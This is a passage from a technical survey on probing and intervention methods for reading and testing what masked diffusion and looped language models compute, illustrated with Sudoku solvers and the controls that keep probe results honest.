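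The first objection matters for Sudoku, where the greater concern is that a probe deduces the answer rather than memorises it. A more suitable control would test deduction directly by assigning a random digit to every possible set of visible digits in a row and training the probe to name that digit at the row's masked cells. The assigned digit depends only on the clues and is unrelated to the solution. If the probe could name it on new puzzles, that would show that the probe can compute with the clues, and its success on the correct digits would be weaker evidence that the model had computed them.

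Shuffling the correct labels among the puzzles is a simpler control, but it can't show whether a probe solves the problem itself. With shuffled labels, no probe can beat the base rates on new puzzles, however flexible it is. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for a bracket-matching task averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, close to the baseline of 24.23%, while the real probes reached 100%. This rules out an error in the fitting procedure, but a probe that counted the brackets itself would have produced the same results.

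*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, has the same limit. It compares increasingly wide probes on true and shuffled labels. If only the scores on true labels improve with width, the hidden states contain information that wider probes can use, but those probes may still have done the last part of the computation.

Testing probes on new examples is essential. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) fitted MLP probes to several language models, and 591 of the probes had the right token among their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples. On test examples, only 165 of those 591 probes had it in their top ten at least half of the time, and the other 426 did less than 10% of the time.

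### Untrained models, random features and the input alone

Another approach is to fit the same probe to data that contains the clues but none of the model's learned computation, such as the hidden states of an untrained copy of the network or the board itself. The untrained network's random weights still mix information between cells, so a probe on its hidden states shows how well the architecture and the probe together can predict the masked cells. Replacing the hidden states with random numbers tests only whether the probe can appear to succeed on unrelated data.

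*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used all three on Pythia, a family of left-to-right models with public checkpoints from throughout training. One task was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". After 512 training steps, a linear probe on the hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. Probes given only the prompt tokens or random numbers stayed near chance. The model's own output was also at chance, so a direct readout would have missed the information.

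(A random projection, which compresses each hidden state into a few random combinations of its values, is not a random-feature control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that it preserves some of the original information, so it tests the effect of compression and doesn't give a chance baseline.)

A probe's apparent advantage can depend on which input-only reader it is compared with. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, sampled answers to logic questions from a looped model and took the first 48 tokens of each, before any answer appeared. A probe on the hidden states predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the final answer would be correct, while the model's confidence in its tokens gave 0.515. On a second set of questions, a similar probe compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and scored the correct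 one higher 74% of the time. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well on both tests, so much of the information was already in the visible text.

A probe on hidden states is more fairly compared with a probe of the same kind and size on the raw board than with a Sudoku solver. A solver gets every cell right, so no probe could beat it, and its success shows only that the clues determine the answer. A linear probe on the raw board can already rule out digits, so a linear probe on hidden states needs to do clearly better than that.

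Even then, the probe may be doing part of the deduction. The model might only list the possible digits for each cell, with the probe taking the final step. Solving depth helps in judging how much the model has done. In the small-board example, the linear probe adds one round of crossing out to whatever the model has done. If a linear probe reads digits at depth 5 from the original clues, and fails on an untrained network, the model has probably done most of the deduction.

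### Reading position or progress instead

A probe can also succeed by reading something that only correlates with the answer, such as format, difficulty, or how far the model has got in its output.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two controls to test whether a trained probe was solving the problem itself. They had two left-to-right models write chains of thought for 25 tasks. They then copied the hidden state at each token into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether it now answered correctly. They trained a linear probe to predict this from the copied state alone. States from early in a chain led to correct answers more often than later ones, so the probe could do fairly well using only a state's position.

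In the first control, all states at the same position share one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising positions. In the second, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer show which states succeeded. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 25 tasks.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
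|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

For LLaMA, selectivity is therefore 0.221 against the first control and 0.284 against the second. Reading position explains only a small part of the probes' success. But the averages include one failure, on a causal judgement task, where Qwen's probe reached just 0.524 and did slightly worse than the first control.

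Shuffling within positions also mixes labels from different questions, so the second control can't rule out that a probe recognises questions on which most states succeed. Ruling that out would require comparing successful and failed states from the same chain.

In a masked diffusion model, the equivalent of position is the share of tokens that the sampler has already filled in. Neither LLaDA nor Dream receives this share as an input. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) trained MLP probes to predict it from the hidden state at a single position. In LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variance at every layer, and the results for Dream were similar. Predictions were slightly better from masked positions than from filled ones.

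Progress can show whether the model's prediction is likely to be right, even though it doesn't show which digit belongs in a cell. Suppose 40 of 100 predictions from early in a run are correct, and 90 of 100 from late in the run. As with easy and hard boards, a probe can do well here without any information about individual cells: one that reads only progress has an AUROC of 0.77. Without progress, the probe could at best give every prediction the overall rate of 0.65, for an NLL of 0.647. With progress, it can give early predictions 0.4 and late ones 0.9, which lowers the NLL to 0.499.

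This may have helped the probe in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, which detected wrong digits just before the model filled the cells. The sampler filled those cells at different steps, and early and late choices may have had different error rates. One could check this by comparing only cells from boards with the same number of masks, or by shuffling the labels among such cells, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did among positions.

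### Probes for correct cells in Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang's experiment shows that a rising probe score can easily mislead. The hierarchical reasoning model updates two sets of hidden states, a high-level set that goes to the output layer and a low-level set that helps update the high-level one. At several stages, the researchers trained probes on each cell's hidden state to predict whether the network's current digit was correct, and whether that digit appeared elsewhere in the cell's row, column or block.

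Accuracy on the first question rose from 71.3% after the first stage to 82.5% after the last for the high-level state, and from about 74% to about 88% for the rule violations. One possible explanation is that the network becomes better at representing its own errors.

However, the network also makes fewer errors as it goes on. In a separate test on 1,000 puzzles, it ended with 81.8% of cells correct. When Rodrigues and Kang stopped updating the high-level state near the start, the final accuracy was 9.1 points lower, at 72.7%, roughly the accuracy the network had reached when the updates stopped.

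| Method | Early | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the high-level state | 71.3% | 82.5% |
| Answering "correct" for every cell | about 73% | about 82% |

The probe did no better than a rule that ignores the hidden states, so the network's own improvement could account for the whole rise. The two rows come from different samples of puzzles, so a difference of about a point means little. The violation probes should also be compared with such a rule, because violations become rarer as more cells become correct. Computing AUROC within each board would avoid the problem, since it doesn't reward a probe for giving every cell the more common answer.

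Rodrigues and Kang also tried MLP probes with layers of 512 and 256 units, which have about 394,000 parameters, compared with about 500 for a linear probe with a yes-or-no output. Across the six Sudoku properties they tested, the MLP probes' average accuracy was 0.68 points higher than the linear probes' on the high-level state and 0.08 points lower on the low-level state. The extra capacity did not let the probes compute much more from a single cell's hidden state.

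On mazes, MLPs gained up to 17.4 points on the low-level state, mostly in predicting whether the network's path connected the start to the goal. Either the network stored this information in a nonlinear form, or the MLP computed it from simpler features. The gain is consistent with both explanations, and a control task of matching difficulty would help distinguish them.

### Values the model computes and values in the prompt

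A probe's success is most informative when the answer does not appear in the input. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared probes for values written in the prompt with probes for values the model had to compute. In one test, probes tried to recover the final value of a variable in a Python program on trials where the model had answered wrongly. They scored 2.8 to 3.7 times as high as a random choice from all ten possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as high as a random choice from the values in the prompt, so most of the apparent success disappeared.

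Other tests showed the same pattern. In a task that describes the contents of several boxes and then changes them, probes recovered the original contents with 54% to 87% accuracy but the current contents with at most 29%. In a third test, where models had to predict a program's output, probes recovered the program's input much more accurately than its output. That result is weak evidence, because each model made only 7 to 12 errors and the researchers had planned for at least 40.

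They did find one clear case of a computed value, in which six models followed a variable through programs that never stated the value. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often recover the right value, at 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline. But the probe never did better than the model's own output scores, which often ranked the right value second.

In Sudoku, every digit usually appears on the board, so knowing that a digit is present does little to narrow down a masked cell's value. The crossing-out baseline is the Sudoku equivalent of guessing among the values in the prompt.

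### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers tracking a model over time can keep the same probe or fit a new one at each point. Ravulapalli and Chadha did both as a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The accuracy of a probe fitted at the start and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792.

A frozen probe and a new one can give different results because a model may keep information but move it. If a linear probe reads a signal along one direction in the hidden state, and training rotates the signal by 60 degrees, the frozen probe picks up only half of the signal's original strength. A new probe can find the new direction. The gap between 0.714 and 0.792 shows that the old probe fit the later model less well, but as Ravulapalli and Chadha note, the gap doesn't distinguish moved information from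 lost information.

Probing several denoising steps or loops means choosing between reusing one probe and fitting a new one at each. A probe fitted at the last loop can miss information that earlier loops store in a different format, just as the logit lens can in earlier layers. Refitting avoids this problem, but each new probe can learn new shortcuts and so needs its own controls.

It can help to test probes on loops both before and after the one they were trained on. In Kirin's looped model, probes trained on the first loop to rank finished answers lost between 0.11 and 0.21 in accuracy on the fourth, which on its own would suggest that the format had changed. But probes trained on the fourth loop did about as well on the first as probes trained there, within 0.02 at two of the three layers compared. Kirin concludes that the direction was largely the same throughout, and that the signal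 in the first loop was too weak to fit a good probe.

### When a poor score means a poor reading

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a probe's failure that the information is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen point. The model may store it nonlinearly, in another layer, or at another position. Sapunov's Sudoku network, for example, did part of its computation in memory vectors that don't belong to any cell.

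A probe can also fail for lack of data. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted one probe to a Pythia model's final hidden state and another to its output scores for 25 possible answers. The hidden state determines those scores, so an ideal probe on the hidden state would do at least as well as one on the scores. But at an early checkpoint, the hidden-state probe's NLL was 1.81 nats higher than the other probe's on trials that the model got wrong. With only 20 training examples per answer, the probe missed information that the hidden state contained. A useful precaution is to check that a probe can read something the hidden state is known to contain, such as the clues.

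Direct readouts also produce false negatives. *Less is More* describes a tiny recursive model, a simplified relative of the hierarchical reasoning model, with two hidden states. One of them gives no sensible digits when passed through the output layer, yet one more update by the network can turn it into a solution. The output layer is therefore unsuitable for judging what that state contains. Because the update also uses the current answer, this result doesn't show that the state contains the solution on its own.

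A direct readout uses no separate predictor that could solve the problem itself. However, it reads only information that the model has put into the format for its next prediction, and even then the readout can be badly calibrated.

Suppose a cell holds 3 or 4 equally often, and the model always gives the 4 a score of 0. It gives the 3 a score of −1 when 3 is correct and −2 when 4 is correct. The 4 always ranks first, so top-1 accuracy is 50%. The mean NLL is 0.720, slightly worse than the 0.693 from giving each digit a probability of 0.5, even though the right digit can always be read from the 3's score. A probe on the hidden state would be right whenever the model was wrong, but this would not show that the output layer had lost the information.

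Ravulapalli and Chadha propose comparing a probe on the hidden states with a probe on the output scores. On 193 trials that a late Pythia checkpoint got wrong, the two probes differed by only 0.007 nats, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. They therefore found no sign that the output layer had discarded any information. The same test would work on masked cells. A researcher could fit one small probe to the nine digit scores and another to the hidden state, using the same puzzles, and compare their NLL on new ones.

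## Does the model use what can be read at masked positions?

The training loss scores each masked position on its own token, so we should expect a low NLL there whether or not the model uses that prediction when computing other cells. Showing that the model does use it requires intervening on the model's internal representation at the masked cell.

He and colleagues built a network in which no information passes between masked cells, so a prediction at one masked cell cannot improve the predictions at others in the same step. The network still solved 68.1% of its Sudokus, which requires good predictions in many masked cells.

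### Cutting the links between blanks

A transformer moves information between positions by attention. In each layer, a position takes in a weighted mixture of the hidden states at other positions. In a standard masked diffusion model, every position can attend to every other. He and colleagues trained a second version in which each masked position attends only to itself and to visible tokens. Visible tokens attend only to one another, so they can't pass information between masked positions either.

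The researchers compared the two versions on Sudoku, Countdown and Zebra puzzles. In a Zebra puzzle, clues determine which attributes belong to which house. The sampler filled positions either in random order or by taking the most confident of eight candidates at each step.

| Task | Filling order | Standard model | No links between blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | random | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| Sudoku | most confident | 80.2% | 68.1% |
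| Zebra | random | 26.6% | 14.3% |
| Zebra | most confident | 96.9% | 71.5% |
| Countdown | random | 17.9% | 9.4% |
| Countdown | most confident | 27.3% | 18.4% |

In every row, accuracy was lower without the links between blanks. The sampler also uses the predictions, and on Sudoku this mattered more than the links. Choosing cells by confidence raised the standard model's score by 68 points, while the links added 12.

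In another experiment, He and colleagues varied how many other blanks a single trained model could use when filling one, without retraining it. Each blank in this model attends to the visible tokens and to the blanks ahead of it in a queue, so they moved more blanks ahead of the one about to be filled. Accuracy generally rose with the number of blanks ahead. On ordinary text, generative perplexity fell from about 48 to 40, compared with 36.48 for a standard masked diffusion model.

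Only the model trained on Sudoku puzzles showed no strong trend. A model trained to generate complete boards did show one when it had to solve puzzles. He et al. suspect that the training data explains the difference. So far, the evidence from an unchanged network is weakest for the kind of model the Sudoku probe would be used on.

Extra positions might also help by letting the network do more computation. To test this, He and colleagues used a model that generates text from left to right but also predicts tokens further ahead, then discards those predictions. It solved 53.6% of the Sudoku puzzles, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary left-to-right model, and 68.8% of the Zebra puzzles, compared with 54.7%.

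They then trained versions with different numbers of extra positions to generate 36-by-36 Sudokus, and scored how closely the boards followed the rules. When the model was also trained to predict the tokens at the extra positions, the boards improved as the number of positions grew, and with a window of 128 tokens they scored close to those of a masked diffusion model. Adding positions made the boards worse when the loss covered only the next token.

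This rules out extra room as the whole explanation, but the extra predictions may help during training rather than at run time. All positions share the same weights, so the network may learn more about Sudoku when it has more prediction targets. Each number of positions had its own training run, so these results mix the two effects. The queue experiment separates them because it keeps the weights the same.

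### What a retrained model can show

The drop from 80.2% to 68.1% shows that training without links between blanks gives a worse Sudoku solver, at least for networks of about 21 million parameters. It doesn't measure how much the original network relies on those links. The retrained network may have learned a substitute, such as working out the neighbours' digits separately at each blank, so the original could depend on the links for much more than 12 points. The links might also matter mainly because they make training easier.

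Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) found in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* that retraining can change a network's internal workings a great deal. They compared left-to-right models with masked diffusion models that other researchers had made by training those models further. In each model, they ranked the connections between components by their estimated influence on the answer and kept the top 1,000.

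The left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B and its descendant Dream shared about 324 of those connections on a sentence-completion task that depends on picking the right name, but only about 16 on Countdown. Dream's retraining also changed what the model had to predict, so it was a bigger change than the one He and colleagues made. The comparison still shows that a model and its retrained descendant can handle the same task through largely different connections.

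A researcher could instead cut the links in the trained model, which gives it no chance to learn a substitute. But the later layers would then receive mixtures of hidden states unlike any in training, and accuracy might fall for that reason alone. Swapping in hidden states from a similar puzzle disrupts the later layers less, because the model produces such states in normal use.

Revealing the correct digit in one masked cell does not show whether the model was already using that digit to predict another. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures how much one masked position depends on another by revealing the true token at the other position and computing the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. On the small board, revealing the 4 would settle the harder cell for a model that only crosses out digits, but it would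 hardly change the prediction of a model that had already deduced the 4 and used it. A small change can therefore mean either that the two cells are unrelated or that the model has already made full use of the link. The paper calls this quantity unresolved dependency, and it is useful for deciding what to fill next.

### Swapping hidden states at padding tokens

When an answer is shorter than the space allowed, a diffusion language model pads the rest with end-of-sequence tokens. Breckner and Schuster (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*, tested whether the model uses these positions as a hidden scratchpad. Although the padding is visible rather than masked, it raises the same question because the tokens themselves contain no information about the problem.

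Models did better when they had more space than the answer needed. More space also meant more denoising steps, so Breckner and Schuster separated the two by fixing the number of masks and steps and appending between 1 and 128 padding tokens. The tasks were adding and subtracting small numbers, tracking objects moved between boxes, and solving four-by-four Sudoku.

In two of the three models, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, they next copied the hidden states at the padding positions from a run on one problem (the donor) into a run on another, at the same layer. If the model then gave the donor problem's answer, it must have used information about that problem from the padding.

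| Task | Effect of more padding | Effect of swapping hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Both models improve quickly and are near their best with four tokens | Answers change, more so in LLaDA 1.5 |
| Tracking objects | Both jump between one token and two, then gain little | Both give the donor's answer more often than the original; the effect is stronger in LLaDA 1.5 |
| Sudoku | From 1 to 128 tokens, LLaDA 1.5 gains 10% and Dream 3% | Outputs remain closer to the original answer than to the donor's |

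Breckner and Schuster swapped one layer at a time and plotted the share of each kind of answer by layer, but they don't give the numbers. Added padding hardly helped the third model, LLaDA 2.0-mini, and with 64 or more padding tokens its output began to break down. Its developers trained it to fill in text in blocks that can attend only to themselves and earlier blocks, so it had less opportunity to learn to use padding at the end.

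The Sudoku swaps are weak evidence. Breckner and Schuster count many of them as successes, but a failed swap would also produce outputs that stay closer to the original answer.

The object-tracking result is much clearer. It shows that information at the padding positions affects the answer, but not that the model computed anything there. The two problems in each pair described the same boxes and moves and differed only in which box the question named. The padding might have held the name of that box, which the model then used to work out the answer at other positions. The problems in each addition pair differed in their plus and minus signs, and the padding might likewise have held those signs.

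Breckner and Schuster report that padding helped both LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, even though fine-tuning left the padding visible and so the loss did not cover it. This is also in some tension with He and colleagues' finding that untrained extra positions do harm. In a large pretrained model, a position may not need its own prediction target to be useful.

### Changing what a Sudoku network holds

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, altered specific pieces of information inside a left-to-right network that solves Sudokus. The eight-layer network writes one placement at a time, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5, including wrong guesses that it later withdraws. It solved 97.5% of the test puzzles. Because it has no masked cells, the researchers probed the hidden state at the marker where the clues end.

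Linear probes for the digit in each cell peaked at about 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a given digit already appears in a given row, column or block were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. The network seems to organise the board by row, column and block, so probing it cell by cell recovers less of the information it encodes.

To test whether the network uses what probes can read from its hidden state, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards and the digit that the network was about to place on each. They changed the hidden state along three probe directions so that the digit appeared to be already present in the target cell's row, column and block. They took the new values from the same board one step later, when the digit was in place. The table shows the results for each layer, numbered from zero. Before the change, the placement's score in the output layer averaged 16.8.

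| Layer | Drop in the placement's score | Top prediction changed | New top prediction legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| 3 | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 99.7% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 21.8 | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| 7 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

The network almost always dropped the placement that now seemed illegal, and most of its new choices were legal on the real board, so the change did more than scramble its output. But the effect was already large in the first three layers, before the network had built the representation that the probes read well in later layers. Testing equally large changes in random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to these probes.

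Two further experiments had tighter controls. Some attention heads concentrate on particular rows, columns or blocks. When the researchers replaced the output of a head focused on rows 7 to 9 with its average over many puzzles, the scores of illegal placements rose by 1.69 in those rows and fell by 0.22 in the others. Two other heads gave similar results.

The last layer also has 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, Kniazev and Fijalkow set the neuron for the cell about to be filled to its average activation. The probability of the correct placement in that cell fell by 0.585, while the score for the other cell rose slightly. The other cell is a good control because it is on the same board and equally easy to fill.

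These neurons raise the scores of all nine digits in their cell by about the same amount. Just before they act, the correct digit already ranks first in its cell 98.77% of the time. They therefore affect whether the network fills the cell now, not which digit it writes. An answer can be readable before the network writes it, and separate parts of the network can determine what to write and when to write it.

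### Why deleting one direction is not enough

A common way to test use is to delete the direction that a probe reads and see whether the model still does its task. For a hidden state $h$ and a probe direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1, the altered state is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

*Refit the Probe* uses a small example to show that the drop in performance after deleting a probe's direction, whether large or small, doesn't establish whether the model needs the information. Suppose the hidden state stores the same value $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0,y)$, from which a new probe can still recover $y$. If the later layers read the first copy, the model fails. If they read the second, the model works as before, even though it may need $y$.

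In the study's real networks, a new probe trained after deleting one direction had accuracy within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. A better test repeats the deletion until no linear probe can beat chance, then compares the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

Deleting the full set of directions instead of just one changed the conclusion on two tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and tracking successive rearrangements of three objects. Deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the full set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while random deletions reduced it by no more than 3.9%.

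In the tenth combination, the average drop was 46%, but one of the four networks showed no drop. In that network, removing 23 directions lowered the new probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%), and the network still solved the task. It could therefore do without the linear form of a readable value, though a nonlinear form may have survived.

The random comparison matters because deleting many directions can harm a model whichever directions are chosen. On a bracket-matching task, the procedure removed 100 of the 128 dimensions in a transformer's layer. The transformer lost 93% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 59% under random deletions.

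Kniazev and Fijalkow inserted a false value instead of deleting a true one. Their result is good evidence that the directions affect the network's choices, but it doesn't show that the network would fail without them, since the network might have the same information in another form.

The small Sudoku has a similar redundancy. The harder cell in its top row must be 3 because the cell to its right is 4, and also because the gap two rows below it is 4. Suppose a researcher replaces the hidden state at the right-hand cell with one from the relabelled copy of the board, where that cell holds 3. If the model still predicts 3 in the harder cell, it may not be using the right-hand cell, or it may be relying on the gap below. Replacing the hidden states at both cells at once would remove both sources of information.

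If the prediction then switches to 4, the model is using information from those two cells, though perhaps only clues stored there. The researcher can check this with donor boards that have different clues but the same digits in those two cells. A model that relies on the deduced digits should keep its prediction. The researcher needs to repeat the test at several layers, because the information may already have moved to the harder cell before the swap.

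### Latent tokens that a model can do without

Some left-to-right models, such as Coconut and CODI, replace written reasoning with latent tokens. Before answering, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input several times. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether the answers depend on these tokens. They trained small models to use six latent tokens, then stopped the reasoning after zero to five tokens and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

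On two sets of logic questions, the models needed almost none of the latent tokens. Yet on the harder set, ProsQA, Coconut got 98.0% right, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer immediately. Coconut's advantage may therefore come from its training rather than from the latent tokens at run time.

Coconut's developers read the probabilities of candidate answers from its latent tokens and concluded that the model was searching many possibilities in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result shows that the model doesn't need such a search in the latent tokens to answer these questions. As they acknowledge, it might still search when it has the tokens and use another method when it doesn't.

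Altering the tokens while leaving them in place addresses that possibility. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) altered Coconut's latent tokens and found little effect on its reasoning. It suggests that these tokens pick up superficial shortcuts in the training data.

On school mathematics, by contrast, Coconut and CODI needed about half to two-thirds of their latent tokens before the answer stopped changing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the output layer to each latent token and searched the ten likeliest words or numbers for the steps of a known solution. When numbers given in the question were counted, they found a complete solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's, compared with 36% and 24% of their wrong answers. Solutions from other problems were found at most 8% of the time, even with five tries per problem, so the search did not match just any solution.

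The decoded solutions thus come from a task where the models need some of their latent tokens, but this doesn't show that the models use the particular numbers that the output layer reveals. In one problem, Coconut's tokens contain 10 × 3 = 30 and 5 × 8 = 40, and its answer is 70. A direct test would replace the hidden state that decodes to 30 with one that decodes to 50 and check whether the answer becomes 90.

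## Does uncommitted work carry over to the next step?

Uncommitted work does not carry over in a standard masked diffusion model, because the network discards its hidden states after each step and starts again from the visible tokens. If the model still predicts the right digit for a masked cell one step later, it has computed that digit again.

On the small board, suppose the model gives the 4 in the third row a probability of 0.95, but the sampler commits only the 4 in the top row. The next step receives the board with that one digit added, but not the 0.95. The earlier prediction can still matter indirectly, because the sampler compares the model's predictions when it chooses which cell to fill. But if the sampler commits one of 50 masked cells on a full-size Sudoku, there are at most 450 possible changes to the board (50 cells times 9 digits), and the next step receives only the changed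 board.

A standard model doesn't carry uncommitted work into the next step, which limits how much reasoning can build up. Suppose a network can complete two rounds of deduction in one run. Running a standard model three times on the same board repeats the same two rounds, while a model that carried its results forward could complete six. The standard model can't work out a cell that needs more than two rounds until the sampler commits some of the digits that cell depends on.

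### Similar hidden states at successive steps

Work that a model recomputes at each step can look like work it has stored. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA's last-layer hidden states at consecutive steps on ten GSM8K problems. The mean cosine similarity stayed between about 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

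LLaDA computes both sets of states from scratch, so the similarity can't show that anything carried over. The runs filled 128 positions in 64 steps, so only about two tokens changed between consecutive inputs, and a network will usually produce almost the same hidden states from almost the same input. The similarity does suggest that each step repeats much of the previous step's work.

Zhong and colleagues then added a connection that feeds the last layer's hidden states into the first layers of the next step. When they trained this connection and also fine-tuned the original network on 1,000 worked solutions, the accuracy of LLaDA's instruction-tuned version on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, rose from 23.4% to 38.3% with 128-token outputs. When they trained only the connection, accuracy was 23.1%. On GSM8K, training only the connection raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.0%, and training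 both raised it to 74.0%. Training both may have helped more because the network had to learn to use the carried state or because it benefited from the worked solutions, but we can't tell which from these figures alone.

### Carrying hidden states forward

Relay, the method of Rozonover and colleagues, adds the previous step's hidden states to the input of the next:

$$h_{k+1}=f\big(\mathrm{Emb}(x_k)+R(h_k)\big),\qquad \ell_k=\mathrm{UnEmb}(h_{k+1})$$

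Here $x_k$ is the board at step $k$, $\mathrm{Emb}$ turns its tokens into vectors, $h_k$ is the carried state, $R$ is a small module that prepares the state for reuse, and $f$ is the main network. The output layer, $\mathrm{UnEmb}$, turns the new hidden states into digit scores $\ell_k$. The carried state is zero at the start of a puzzle.

Relay passes on the same vector that the output layer reads. At a masked cell, this vector contains the model's last prediction for that cell, and possibly much more. Rozonover and colleagues leave open what the vector encodes and whether researchers could probe or steer it.

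Relay is trained on pairs of consecutive steps. The loss at the second step also adjusts how the network computes the state at the first, so the network learns to produce a state that is useful to the next step. To see which parts of the method mattered, an experiment compared four trained versions of a Sudoku network with about seven million parameters on 2,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme. The table gives the results with tied embeddings, meaning that the network uses the same vectors to represent digits at its input and to score them at its output.

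| Training | Puzzles solved | Average passes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: random cells masked | 20.3% | 13.8 |
| Rollout: the model chooses which cells to reveal | 38.7% | 12.5 |
| Rollout with an untrained carry | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| Full Relay | 62.7% | 7.4 |

Rollout training accounts for the first 18 points, although it carries nothing forward. It trains the network on the kinds of partly filled boards that its own choices produce, with correct digits in the filled cells.

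In the third version, the network learns to read the carried state, but the loss never rewards an earlier step for writing a better one. The hidden states left over from ordinary prediction were apparently useful enough to add another 20 points and cut the number of passes by about 40%. Training the network to write the state added only 4 points. The full method's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across training runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

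The 20-point gain is good evidence that a carried state helps a Sudoku network, but it comes from comparing networks trained separately. Training with a carried state might also have made the network better at solving a board in a single pass. Checking that would require removing the state from the trained network.

When Rozonover and colleagues adapted a text model with 1.5 billion parameters, the benefit was instead a reduction in passes. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, full Relay needed 88 passes on average, compared with 118 for rollout training without a carry, and the two solved similar shares of the tasks (42.1% and 42.7%). On a second set, both versions solved 46.6% and used about the same number of passes.

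### Carrying predictions forward

A model can also pass on its predictions for masked positions in place of its hidden states. Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, replace the plain mask symbol with a blend of the mask and the likeliest tokens from the previous step:

$$\tilde{x}=(1-\lambda)\,m+\lambda\sum_{i\in\text{top-}k}\pi_i v_i$$

The mask symbol is $m$, the $v_i$ are the $k$ likeliest tokens, and the weights $\pi_i$ are their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The value of $\lambda$ rises as the entropy of the prediction falls, so a confident prediction replaces more of the mask.

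Suppose the model gives 3 a probability of 0.60 and 4 a probability of 0.36 in the harder cell of the small board. With $k=2$, the rescaled weights are 0.625 and 0.375. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the next step receives a mixture of 20% mask, 50% "3" and 30% "4" in that cell. The cell is still uncommitted, but its input to the next step is no longer only the mask.

Soft masking adds only three trainable parameters, which control how $\lambda$ depends on entropy. During training, the network first predicts the masked tokens from ordinary masks. It then uses those predictions to build the soft masks for a second pass, and only the second pass counts towards the loss. Hersche and colleagues found that soft masking lowered perplexity in a small text model and improved Dream's performance on programming tasks, particularly when Dream had few steps to finish.

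*Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise recycles information from tokens that the sampler computes and then discards. It reports accuracy gains of 4 to 11 percentage points across a range of tests.

With soft masking, an NLL measured at one step scores a prediction that the next step will receive. This also makes the NLL harder to interpret, because a fall may mean that the model has made another deduction, or only that it has received its own earlier guess as input and given it a higher probability. The same feedback could also raise the probability of a wrong digit.

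### Resetting the state

*Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025) carries last-layer hidden states between steps, much like Relay with an untrained carry. In Game of 24, where the model must combine given numbers to make 24, the method raised the success rate of an 85-million-parameter model from 47% to 63%. Interrupting a model is one way to test whether it uses accumulated state.

A separate test on ordinary text reset the state every $k$ steps of a 1,024-step run, replacing it with one computed from the current text alone, so the model still received a familiar kind of input. Generative perplexity improved as the interval between resets grew. The network was the same throughout, so differences in training can't explain the improvement, and carrying the state across many steps seems to help. But the runs committed different tokens, so the test doesn't show how much carrying the state over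 would improve predictions on the same partly written text.

Replacing the state with zeros can be more disruptive. In *MetaState*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA and Dream a small memory that persists between steps. They kept the original networks unchanged and trained new modules to write to the memory, update it and feed it back into the input. The table shows accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions.

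| Version | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, HumanEval | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 78.5% | 37.2% | 74.8% | 56.1% |
| With memory | 79.5% | 39.6% | 78.1% | 59.8% |
| Memory zeroed at every step | 62.6% | 23.8% | 77.6% | 61.0% |

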